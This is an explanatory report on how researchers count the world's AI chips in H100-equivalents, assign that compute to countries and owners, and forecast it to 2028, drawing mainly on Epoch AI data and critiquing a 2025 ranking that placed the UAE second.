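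The count is most reliable for training. The training text is known in advance, so chips can process thousands of tokens together, as they do when reading a prompt, and arithmetic limits their speed more often than memory does. Researchers also measure training runs in operations, so a fleet's rated speed and utilisation are enough to work out how long a run would take. The count is less reliable for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, because writing those attempts is inference and depends on memory in the same way.

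The Inference Performance Index is the better guide to questions about use, such as how many agents a country's data centres could run. These questions are becoming more pressing. Epoch AI thinks compute will probably run short soon if current trends continue, particularly for agents with long contexts. Where electricity is the limit, agents per megawatt is more useful than agents per chip. A company choosing hardware should test its own workload. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), another benchmark for agents, by researchers at Edinburgh and Imperial College, reports "no single winner to crown" among the chips it compares.

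H100e remains the most practical unit for national totals, because AgentPerf's first results and AgentX's line-up in August covered only Nvidia and AMD chips, not the Huawei chips that matter for China. But a total in H100e is much more informative with a breakdown by chip and system, because a million H100e in old eight-chip servers can support a very different number of users than a million in new racks.

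## How do researchers know how many AI chips exist?

Researchers mostly estimate the number from company accounts. Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, but publicly traded companies have to report revenue, which researchers can divide by the approximate price of a chip. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia, AMD and Google's TPU. For Amazon and Cambricon, it relies mainly on numbers the companies have disclosed, and for Huawei, on outside analysts. It estimates that all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 add up to about 20 million H100e.

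### Nvidia

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, listing computing and networking separately. Epoch AI takes the computing revenue and assumes that 95 to 99 per cent of it comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It splits the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, then divides each model's revenue by its average price to estimate how many chips were sold.

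The table does this for Nvidia's fiscal year to January 2025, when computing revenue was $102.3 billion. If 97 per cent of that came from hardware, hardware revenue was $99.2 billion. Epoch AI puts the H20's share at about 13 per cent, and Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell chips, which had just gone on sale. The rest is counted as revenue from the H100 and H200, known together as the Hopper generation. The prices are midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.

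| Chip | Share of hardware revenue | Revenue | Average price | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 76% | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 2.67 million |
| B200 | 11% | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 0.75 million |
| H20 | 13% | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.16 million |
| Total | 100% | $99.2 billion | | 4.02 million | 3.58 million |

Epoch AI's full model repeats this calculation many times, with prices and shares picked at random from plausible ranges. It gives nearly the same result for Hopper, about 2.7 million chips in calendar 2024. The H20 result also fits analysts' estimates, reported by Reuters, of about a million H20s shipped in 2024.

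Price is the least certain input. Published prices for an H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some sources quote the price of the chip alone and others quote its share of the price of a complete server. Epoch AI's range for 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, which would put the table's count of Hopper chips between 2.35 million and 3.01 million.

### Checking the model against Nvidia's disclosure

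Outsiders got a rare chance to test these estimates in late 2025, when Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China up to October. (He quoted six million Blackwell dies, and each chip has two.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8 per cent too high for Hopper and 15 per cent too low for Blackwell. The errors partly cancel in H100e, where Huang's figures total 11.6 million and the model's total 10.7 million, a difference of 7 per cent.

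Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap, because 2.54 million chips contain about five million dies, not six million. Epoch AI suggests it may have attributed too much of the 2025 revenue to Hopper, or that some customers bought cheaper versions of Blackwell than it assumes.

The Hopper result is a weaker test of Epoch AI's model than it looks, because Epoch AI used Huang's disclosure when it set its prices. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would buy 5 million chips at that price, so it assumes higher prices. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had inflated its Nvidia prices. The corrected model gave a higher Hopper count than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions until the total was close to its earlier level. The 15 per cent error on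 Blackwell is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy.

### Google and AMD

Google designs its TPUs but buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which orders them from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Researchers can therefore estimate Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and its executives have said that custom AI chips make up around 65 per cent of such revenue, or about $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google.

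Google doesn't publish what it pays per chip, so Epoch AI estimates it by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make. If Broadcom keeps 60 per cent of the selling price as gross profit, Google pays $12,500, close to Epoch AI's central estimate of $12,000. Broadcom's margin could plausibly be from 50 to 65 per cent, so the price could be between $10,000 and $14,300. The same spending buys 43 per cent more chips at $10,000 than at $14,300.

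The mix of chip models matters even more. A billion dollars buys about 370,000 of Google's older TPU v5e chips, with the computing power of 74,000 H100s, or 244,000 v6e chips, with that of 226,000 H100s. In January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and when Google had switched between models. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5 per cent, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36 per cent.

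This method is getting harder to apply as Broadcom gains customers. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts the company's AI chip revenue at $16.7 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Broadcom now also ships TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, so analysts have to subtract more revenue to estimate Google's share.

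AMD reports a single revenue figure for its whole data-centre business, which includes ordinary server CPUs, so researchers have to estimate how much comes from AI chips. AMD disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only narrow their share of the $4.34 billion total to between 40 and 53 per cent.

### Amazon, Cambricon and Huawei

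Amazon rents out its Trainium chips instead of selling them, so analysts can't estimate how many exist by dividing sales revenue by price. You et al. started instead from two campuses that Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and company statements suggested that these held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. The team judged that this was about half of all Trainium2s and estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

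In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "landed" a little over 1.4 million, far below the bottom of that range. Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million, lowering the world total by about 740,000 H100e. Satellite images can show a minimum number of chips, but extrapolating from a few large sites to a company's whole fleet is mostly guesswork.

Cambricon, unusually, publishes unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, but that number includes small, cheap chips for use outside data centres. Epoch AI estimates that these smaller chips sold for an average of 471 yuan in 2024, and divides their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan by that price to get about 7,200 chips. Subtracting them from the total leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590 chips. Revenue from these was about 58,800 yuan per chip, just below the market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan given in press reports.

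The figures for Huawei's chips come entirely from outside analysts, who disagree widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated 152,000 Ascend 910Bs and 653,000 of the faster 910Cs, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000 Ascends, although it may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

Epoch AI leans towards SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100e for the year, with a 90 per cent interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, given that Bernstein's numbers convert to about 390,000 H100e and the Commerce Department's to at most 154,000. In its notes on the data, Epoch AI calls its ranges for Huawei's unit numbers "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally. The disagreement barely affects the world total but greatly affects any estimate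 of China's.

### Which numbers to trust

The counts for Nvidia and Trainium2 are the most reliable because the companies have disclosed totals. Cambricon's unit count is nearly as reliable, but its chip's rating is so uncertain that the conversion to H100e is much less so. Google's count comes next because it relies on an estimated price, followed by AMD's, which relies on estimates of both revenue and price. Huawei's count is the least reliable.

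Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates for Amazon because the evidence is indirect. Amazon's disclosure has largely resolved that concern for Trainium2, but not for its other chips. Estimates of how many older chips Amazon added in 2024 range from 200,000 to a million, and in February 2026 Epoch AI still excluded the new Trainium3 from its totals for lack of evidence.

In most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The interval for the TPU v6e in the last quarter of 2024 is 118,000 to 242,000 chips. The intervals for Nvidia chips are narrower, such as 676,000 to 930,000 Hopper chips in the third quarter of that year. The errors don't fully cancel when many quarters are added up, because an analyst who assumes too high a price for one quarter has probably done the same for the next.

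Researchers can also check chip estimates against the supply of components. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes calculating how much memory, packaging and silicon the estimated chips would have used, then comparing the result with industry estimates of supply. If the chips would have required more high-bandwidth memory than factories had made, the estimate must be wrong.

Epoch AI doesn't count chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel or start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks these and other makers it doesn't track probably account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI compute. It also leaves out gaming chips, though some people use them for AI.

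Epoch AI doesn't subtract failed or retired chips. Its estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so even if owners had scrapped all of those chips, the total at the end of 2025 would fall by only 8 per cent.

The total also includes delivered chips that aren't running yet. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's immediate customer can be a company that assembles servers, so some of these chips haven't reached the data centre's owner. The total doesn't include unsold chips in Nvidia's inventory.

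### The world total

Epoch AI put the world total at more than 15 million H100e when it first released its sales data in January 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* adds that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a total of 17.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's later total of about 20 million covers sales to the end of 2025, but its January release used Nvidia results only up to October. The missing months probably explain most of the difference between Epoch AI's two totals, since the fourth quarter alone added about 4.5 million H100e.

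Voronoi's *Ranked* breaks down that quarter's sales by chip designer. The shares in the table leave out Cambricon and the designers that Epoch AI doesn't track.

| Designer | H100e sold, fourth quarter of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Nvidia's share of all the compute sold up to then was similar, at over 66 per cent, although it had sold only about half of the chips. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at roughly 20 million. This matches the total in H100e because the many slow chips and the fewer fast ones happen to average about one H100 each.

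The stock is much larger now than the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI last updated its sales data on 24 November 2026. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year after 2025, chipmakers would have sold another 22 million H100e by the end of September 2026, for a total of about 42 million. Li found that the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, which implies a similar total, about 40 million, if that year also ended in September. Both totals are extrapolations and are less certain than the figure for the end of 2025.

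### Doubling every seven months or every nine?

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that global computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October it reported that new capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Readers could easily take the first figure to describe the total stock and the second the annual additions, partly because Epoch AI called the first growth in "total available computing capacity".

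Both trends describe sales. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the researchers fitted the earlier trend to the compute sold in each quarter. The findings differ mainly because they cover different years. The January trend includes the sixfold surge of 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, while the October trend starts in 2024. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth multiplies sales by 37.5, an average of 3.3-fold a year.

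The slower rate is the better starting point for forecasts. Three more years of growth would multiply annual sales by about 16 at the slower rate and by 36 at the faster one. Growth may have slowed further within the recent period, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia hadn't booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

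### Who owns the chips?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An earlier version of the estimate, in Epoch AI's newsletter, was about two-thirds.

To divide Nvidia's chips among buyers, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, then splits that half using analysts' estimates. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Epoch AI also checks the shares against buyers' capital spending. If Meta had kept the 11 per cent share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that analysts estimated for 2024, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's fast-growing investment budget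 in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

Google leads the five even though Microsoft buys far more from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. TPUs provide almost 4 million of that. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. The remaining quarter or so belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, to xAI, and to many other businesses and research bodies. It also includes much of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects supported by governments outside the United States but mostly owned by companies. These projects made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

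Ownership figures don't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI counts it under the cloud companies that provide it. OpenAI therefore hardly appears in the ownership figures, even though it has disclosed total data centre power capacity that Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. The owner's nationality is also a poor guide to where the chips are, because American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad and Chinese companies can rent compute outside China.

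## How is compute assigned to a country?

Analysts assign compute to the country where the chips are located (hosted compute), the country of the company or state that owns them (owned compute), or the country of the developer who runs models on them (used compute). The same chips can count toward a different country under each measure. Suppose an American cloud company installs 100,000 H100e of compute in Malaysia and rents all of it to a Chinese AI developer. Malaysia hosts the compute, the United States owns it, and China uses it. Comparing Malaysia's hosted compute with China's used compute would count those chips twice.

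Hosting determines whose grid supplies the power, and use determines who can train and run models. Ownership matters partly because a state can claim legal authority over its companies abroad as well as over what happens on its territory (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*). Malaysia and the United States could therefore both make demands of the data centre in the example. Whether either succeeded would depend on its power to enforce the demand and on how far the company cooperated.

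The US government can also restrict the rental itself. In April 2026 Epoch AI described rentals like this one as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions checks. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

The compute a country uses is the hardest to measure because the terms of most rentals are private. The main public estimates cover only where chips are and who owns or operates them.

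### Counting known clusters

One method is to list every AI cluster researchers can find and add up the performance in each country. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the United States at about 75 per cent of the total and China at 15 per cent. Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues searched company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and records of notable AI models, then looked up each cluster's chips, owner and location. They included a cluster if, when it started running, its rated speed was at least 1 per cent of the leading cluster's. The national shares are based on 470 clusters.

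Pilz and colleagues estimated that their list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute. At 15 per cent coverage, the American clusters on the list would make up about 11 per cent of the world total. The other 85 per cent could be in any country, so judging from the list alone, the US share could be anything from 11 to 96 per cent. Pilz and colleagues believed that the list's distribution was still broadly representative, and later evidence from customs records supports them on the US share.

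China's share is less certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because so little is public. China's share could still be below 15 per cent, because the data also omit most American compute. Google, for example, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but says little about where it installs its TPUs.

The census is now mainly of historical interest. If the world's compute has grown 2.5-fold a year since the census ended in March 2025, chipmakers have sold about four-fifths of today's total since then.

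### Following chips across borders

Customs records cover much more, because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips and almost every chip used elsewhere has to cross a border. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released on 27 October 2026, combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, which is needed to count the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

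The US share seems to be rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese press report on the explorer, puts the US share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent. If the 72 per cent covers the period up to June 2026, and world sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the US share at the end of 2025 was about 68 per cent. Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 75 per cent for that date, but only for "frontier" compute, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

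It can also be hard to tell from customs records where chips end up, because they often travel inside servers that may pass through several countries before reaching a data centre. Trade statistics report the value of those servers in dollars, so researchers still have to estimate how much compute the money bought.

The exporting and importing countries may also report a shipment differently. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's records would assign $3.2 billion of servers to the wrong country.

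The explorer's figures for the United States and China leave about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. Roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, so that share would be about 3.6 million H100e for the Gulf states, the UK, France, Japan, India, Malaysia and all the rest. The actual figure for that date could be somewhat higher, because the US share was probably lower then.

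Europe has perhaps a quarter of this remainder. Europe 2031, a scenario whose compute forecast builds on AI 2027's, puts Europe's current share of world AI compute at roughly 5 per cent, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025. It measures compute in gigawatts, but European data centres use much the same chips as American ones, so the share in H100e should be similar. Five per cent of the world's 20 million H100e is one million. Most European AI compute is in the Nordic countries, which suggests the UK and France together had less than half a million H100e at the start of 2026.

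### Who operates the data centres abroad?

A country that hosts compute may not control it. To study this, Richardson and colleagues identified the companies that run data centres outside the United States. For each of 193 countries, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a combined value of $360 billion.

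Few of the projects had published chip counts, so Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for compute. The table shows their results, which add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because of rounding.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% |
| Companies or bodies from the host country | 10% | 11% |
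| Other foreign operators | 12% | 1% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. That share is a minimum for this sample, because American companies may also run some of the projects with no identified operator. If they ran all of them, the share would be 84 per cent. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56 per cent.

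The sample may not be typical, because asking about "sovereign" projects probably turned up more government-backed schemes and fewer ordinary commercial data centres than a neutral question would have. Richardson and colleagues also expect they undercounted Chinese operators, because public information about them is scarce. Investment is an imperfect measure of compute, since construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. The search also ended before the Gulf states announced their largest projects in 2025.

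Assigning compute by the operator's nationality instead of its location could change national totals substantially. If American companies operate about half of the compute outside the United States and China, their share of the world total is about 81 per cent, compared with the 72 per cent that the United States hosts. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries. One was Saudi Arabia, where American operators accounted for more of the investment than Chinese ones.

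### Why estimates of China's share range from 5 to 18 per cent

Published figures for China differ by more than a factor of three, mostly because they measure different things.

| What the share measures | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips acquired since 2022 | about 18% | 何 |
| Performance of known clusters, early 2025 | 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Power capacity of Chinese-owned AI compute | 11.5% | Europe 2031 |
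| Compute acquired since 2022, by location | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| H100e owned, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | just over 5% | Epoch AI |

China has 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the compute because it relies heavily on slower models such as the H20. On those figures, the average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

Europe 2031 puts China's current share of world compute at 11.5 per cent in gigawatts and 5 per cent in H100e. It attributes the difference to Chinese hardware, which needs more electricity for the same amount of computation.

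China has 5% of the world's compute and 11.5% of the power, so its share of power is 2.3 times its share of compute. The rest of the world has 95% of the compute and 88.5% of the power, a ratio of 0.93. China's fleet therefore needs about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as the rest of the world's.

Europe 2031 uses gigawatts because it mainly concerns power grids and comparing Europe with the United States, where the chips are equally efficient. H100e is the better unit for comparing China's capacity to train models with that of the United States. The two units are easy to mix up because China's 11.5 per cent share of power happens to be close to its 10 per cent share of compute in the customs data. The customs figure is about twice the 5 per cent it should be compared with.

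Smuggled chips could explain much of that remaining gap. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world total. The two figures also cover different periods, and one measures compute by location while the other measures it by ownership.

### The ranking that put the UAE second

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a widely repeated ranking published in August 2025, placed the United Arab Emirates second in the world for AI computing power, with 23.1 million H100e, and China seventh, with 400,000. TRG Datacenters, an American data-centre company, produced the ranking from Epoch AI's cluster database. It also gives chip counts for several countries, so anyone can check the averages.

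| Country | Clusters | Total H100e | AI chips | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 8 | 23,100,000 | 188,000 | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 7,200,000 | 54,000 | 133 |
| France | 18 | 2,400,000 | 989,000 | 2.4 |
| India | 8 | 1,200,000 | 493,000 | 2.4 |
| China | 230 | 400,000 | 629,000 | 0.6 |

An average of 123 H100e per chip is impossible. The fastest AI chips on sale in 2025 were worth about 2.53 H100e by 8-bit speed, and even Nvidia's later Rubin is worth less than nine. With the 2025 chips, 188,000 would provide at most 476,000 H100e, about a fiftieth of the 23.1 million in the ranking. To reach that figure, the UAE would have needed about 9 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, three times as many as Nvidia had shipped to all customers outside China by October 2025.

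The world total also rules out the figure. Five months after the ranking, Epoch AI's first count of chip sales came to just over 15 million H100e for all countries, while the top ten countries in the ranking add up to 79 million.

Planned data centres are the likely cause. TRG Datacenters took 746 clusters from Epoch AI's cluster database and appears to have added the planned ones to those already running. The database marks sites that don't exist yet as "Planned", and users can hide them. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* warns that planned systems may change and that confidence in them is lower.

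One project probably accounts for most of the UAE's total. The ranking gives the country 6.4 gigawatts of power capacity, and in May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Announcements like this often give a site's power capacity but not its number of chips. The planned sites would add to the country's H100e total but not to its chip count, which would explain the implausibly high average H100e per chip.

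However, a plausible average doesn't mean the chips exist. France's 2.4 H100e per chip is about right for a fleet of Blackwells, but its total of 2.4 million H100e is more than twice what all of Europe had at the end of 2025, on the 5 per cent estimate, so the French total must include planned sites too.

China's total has the opposite problem. Its 230 clusters average only about 1,700 H100e each, while a single site in Indiana had 300,000. Epoch AI withholds the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, partly because Chinese owners had reportedly become less open after American think tanks drew attention to them. Rounding can change the size of one cluster by up to a third, but most errors should cancel out across so many clusters. Missing clusters are a bigger problem because they can only lower the total.

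Plans are even harder to find than existing clusters. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters because it had too little information. The ranking therefore compared the Gulf states' announced plans with the part of China's existing fleet that outsiders could verify.

The press reported the numbers as if all the chips were installed. In *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds*, Combs presented the result as a sign that the Gulf's AI ambitions were starting to produce results. Voronoi described the 79 million H100e as computing power that the ten countries already "operate".

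Even if every chip counted in the ranking was a Blackwell, the UAE would have had at most 476,000 H100e and Saudi Arabia 137,000. Chinese companies owned about a million H100e at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

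## How are forecasts to 2028 made?

Forecasters extrapolate from past growth in chip sales, model how many chips factories can make, add up announced data centres, or estimate how much compute customers will want. Extrapolating from sales is the simplest method, and gives a world total of about 200 to 340 million H100e sold by the end of 2028, up from 20 million at the end of 2025.

Forecasters who extend past sales assume that recent growth will continue. Those who model supply assume that they have found the scarcest component and know how fast its makers can expand. Those who add up announcements assume that developers will build what they announce, on time. Those who forecast demand assume that customers can get as much compute as they will pay for. The sales and supply methods work best for world totals. For a single country, forecasters usually have to start from announced sites, because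 chipmakers' accounts rarely show where the chips end up.

### Extending the growth of sales

The calculation starts from sales in 2025, the latest full year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year to about 20 million H100e, so chipmakers added roughly 13 million. The table multiplies these additions by 2 or 2.5 each year. The higher rate continues the trend since 2024, and the lower one allows for a slowdown.

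| Million H100e | Additions double each year | Additions grow 2.5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2026 | 26 | 33 |
| Sold in 2027 | 52 | 81 |
| Sold in 2028 | 104 | 203 |
| Total sold by end of 2028 | 202 | 337 |
| Running at end of 2028, if installation takes three months | 169 | 268 |
| Running at end of 2028, if installation takes six months | 141 | 212 |

At 2.5-fold annual growth, 64 per cent of the compute added from 2026 to 2028 arrives in 2028, and 22 per cent arrives in the last three months of that year. A delay of a few months therefore changes the forecast a lot. If installation takes six months instead of three, the running total at the end of 2028 falls by about 55 million H100e, nearly three times all the compute sold by the end of 2025.

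The growth rate depends on how much buyers spend and how much compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI finds that hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 70 per cent a year, while chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that the amount of compute added each year grows about 2.2-fold annually (1.7 × 1.3). If that growth continues, about 250 million H100e will have been sold worldwide by the end of 2028.

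Spending would have to grow faster, by about 1.9-fold a year, to sustain 2.5-fold growth. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output. It would have to reach about $3.7 trillion in 2028, compared with $2.4 trillion if additions doubled each year. Epoch AI says rapid growth in spending is not guaranteed to continue after 2026.

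### Modelling supply

An AI chip needs processor silicon cut from wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the two. A supply forecaster estimates how fast the output of each can grow, takes the slowest growth rate, and multiplies it by the expected improvement in chip design.

AI 2027 projected that makers of packaging and memory would double their capacity each year, but that more difficult manufacturing would reduce this growth by a factor of about 1.2. The amount of silicon they could turn into chips would therefore grow about 1.65-fold a year. Performance per square millimetre of silicon would also grow 1.35-fold a year, so the chips' total computing power would grow about 2.2-fold a year.

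Wafers looked plentiful by comparison. In 2023 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 2.5 million wafers on its most advanced production lines, enough for 70 million chips the size of an H100. AI chips used about 3 per cent of those wafers.

AI 2027 projected that wafer supply would limit chip production after 2027, cutting growth in the number of chips from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year. If chip designs kept improving at the same rate, the compute sold in 2028 would be only 1.7 times that sold in 2027. Even if sales grew 2.5-fold in both 2026 and 2027, the total at the end of 2028 would be about 270 million H100e instead of 337 million.

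Europe 2031 bases its forecast on an earlier step in the supply chain, the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It forecasts that growth in the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. Supply-chain models can show a slowdown before it appears in sales, but they depend on guesses about how much manufacturers will expand when prices are high.

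### How much compute fits in a gigawatt?

To convert a site's announced power into H100e, an analyst works out how much facility power each chip needs:

Facility power per chip = chip power × server overhead × other computing overhead × building overhead

H100e = (facility power ÷ facility power per chip) × H100e per chip

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, which gives 1,274 watts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, then multiplies by 1.2 for cooling and other building overheads at a hyperscaler's site, or by 1.4 elsewhere. Each H100 therefore needs about 1,740 watts of facility power at a hyperscaler's site and about 2,030 watts elsewhere. The table shows the results for one gigawatt of facility power filled with a single kind of chip.

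| Chip | Facility power per chip (watts) | Chips per gigawatt | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,740–2,030 | 490,000–570,000 | 490,000–570,000 |
| GB200 | 2,510–2,930 | 340,000–400,000 | 860,000–1,010,000 |
| GB300 | 2,920–3,410 | 290,000–340,000 | 740,000–870,000 |
| Rubin | about 4,900–5,700 | 180,000–210,000 | 1,600,000–1,800,000 |

A gigawatt of GB300s counts for fewer H100-equivalents than a gigawatt of the older GB200s, because each GB300 chip is rated at about 1,400 watts instead of 1,200 but has the same 8-bit speed.

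The Rubin row is a rougher estimate. AI 2027, published in April 2025, projected that a Rubin would need 3,300 watts of facility power, against 1,700 for a B200. Epoch AI's method gives at least 2,500 watts for a B200 in a GB200 rack, so both projections were probably too low. The table multiplies Epoch AI's figure by the ratio between the two projections, 1.94. It also assumes that Rubin's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed.

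A site's H100e count therefore depends on when its owner installs the chips. A one-gigawatt site filled with H100s in 2024 would hold about half a million H100e. If construction were delayed and the owner filled the same site with Rubins in 2027, it would hold about 1.7 million.

OpenAI's fleet shows the same effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100e in 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024, and 1.7 million in 1.9 gigawatts a year later. The capacity added that year held about a million H100e per gigawatt, compared with 640,000 for the older capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten months. At those rates, compute per gigawatt grows about 1.4-fold a year.

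The conversion also gives a check on the sales projection. Assuming that all the chips sold in 2026 are GB300s and all those sold in 2027 and 2028 are Rubins, the new chips would need about 210 gigawatts of facility power if additions grow 2.5-fold a year, or about 125 gigawatts if additions double each year. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts.

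TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) counts more than 200 gigawatts of announced data-centre capacity worldwide and forecasts that a little over 100 gigawatts will open in five years. Growth of 2.5-fold would require about twice that capacity in three years. This power requirement makes the lower half of the 200 to 340 million range easier to believe, although chips more efficient than Rubin may arrive before the end of 2028, and developers may find power faster than TechInsights expects.

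### How often do large sites open on time?

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks 377 campuses of more than 100 megawatts each that developers proposed between 2021 and 2025. Together they would have a capacity of 306 gigawatts, not all of it for AI. Developers proposed more than half of this capacity in 2025.

Among the proposals from 2021 to 2024, only 12 per cent had any part running. Another 37 per cent were moving ahead but had nothing running yet, and 48 per cent were uncertain, late or stalled. Developers had cancelled only 3 per cent. An analyst who removes only cancelled projects will therefore still count many that have stalled.

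Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed campuses, and half of those to reach their planned power, so it concludes that operators will use 25 per cent of the planned power. That seems too low as an estimate of capacity, because it leaves out the campuses that open but fall short of their plans. If those campuses reached half their planned power on average, the total would be 37.5 per cent.

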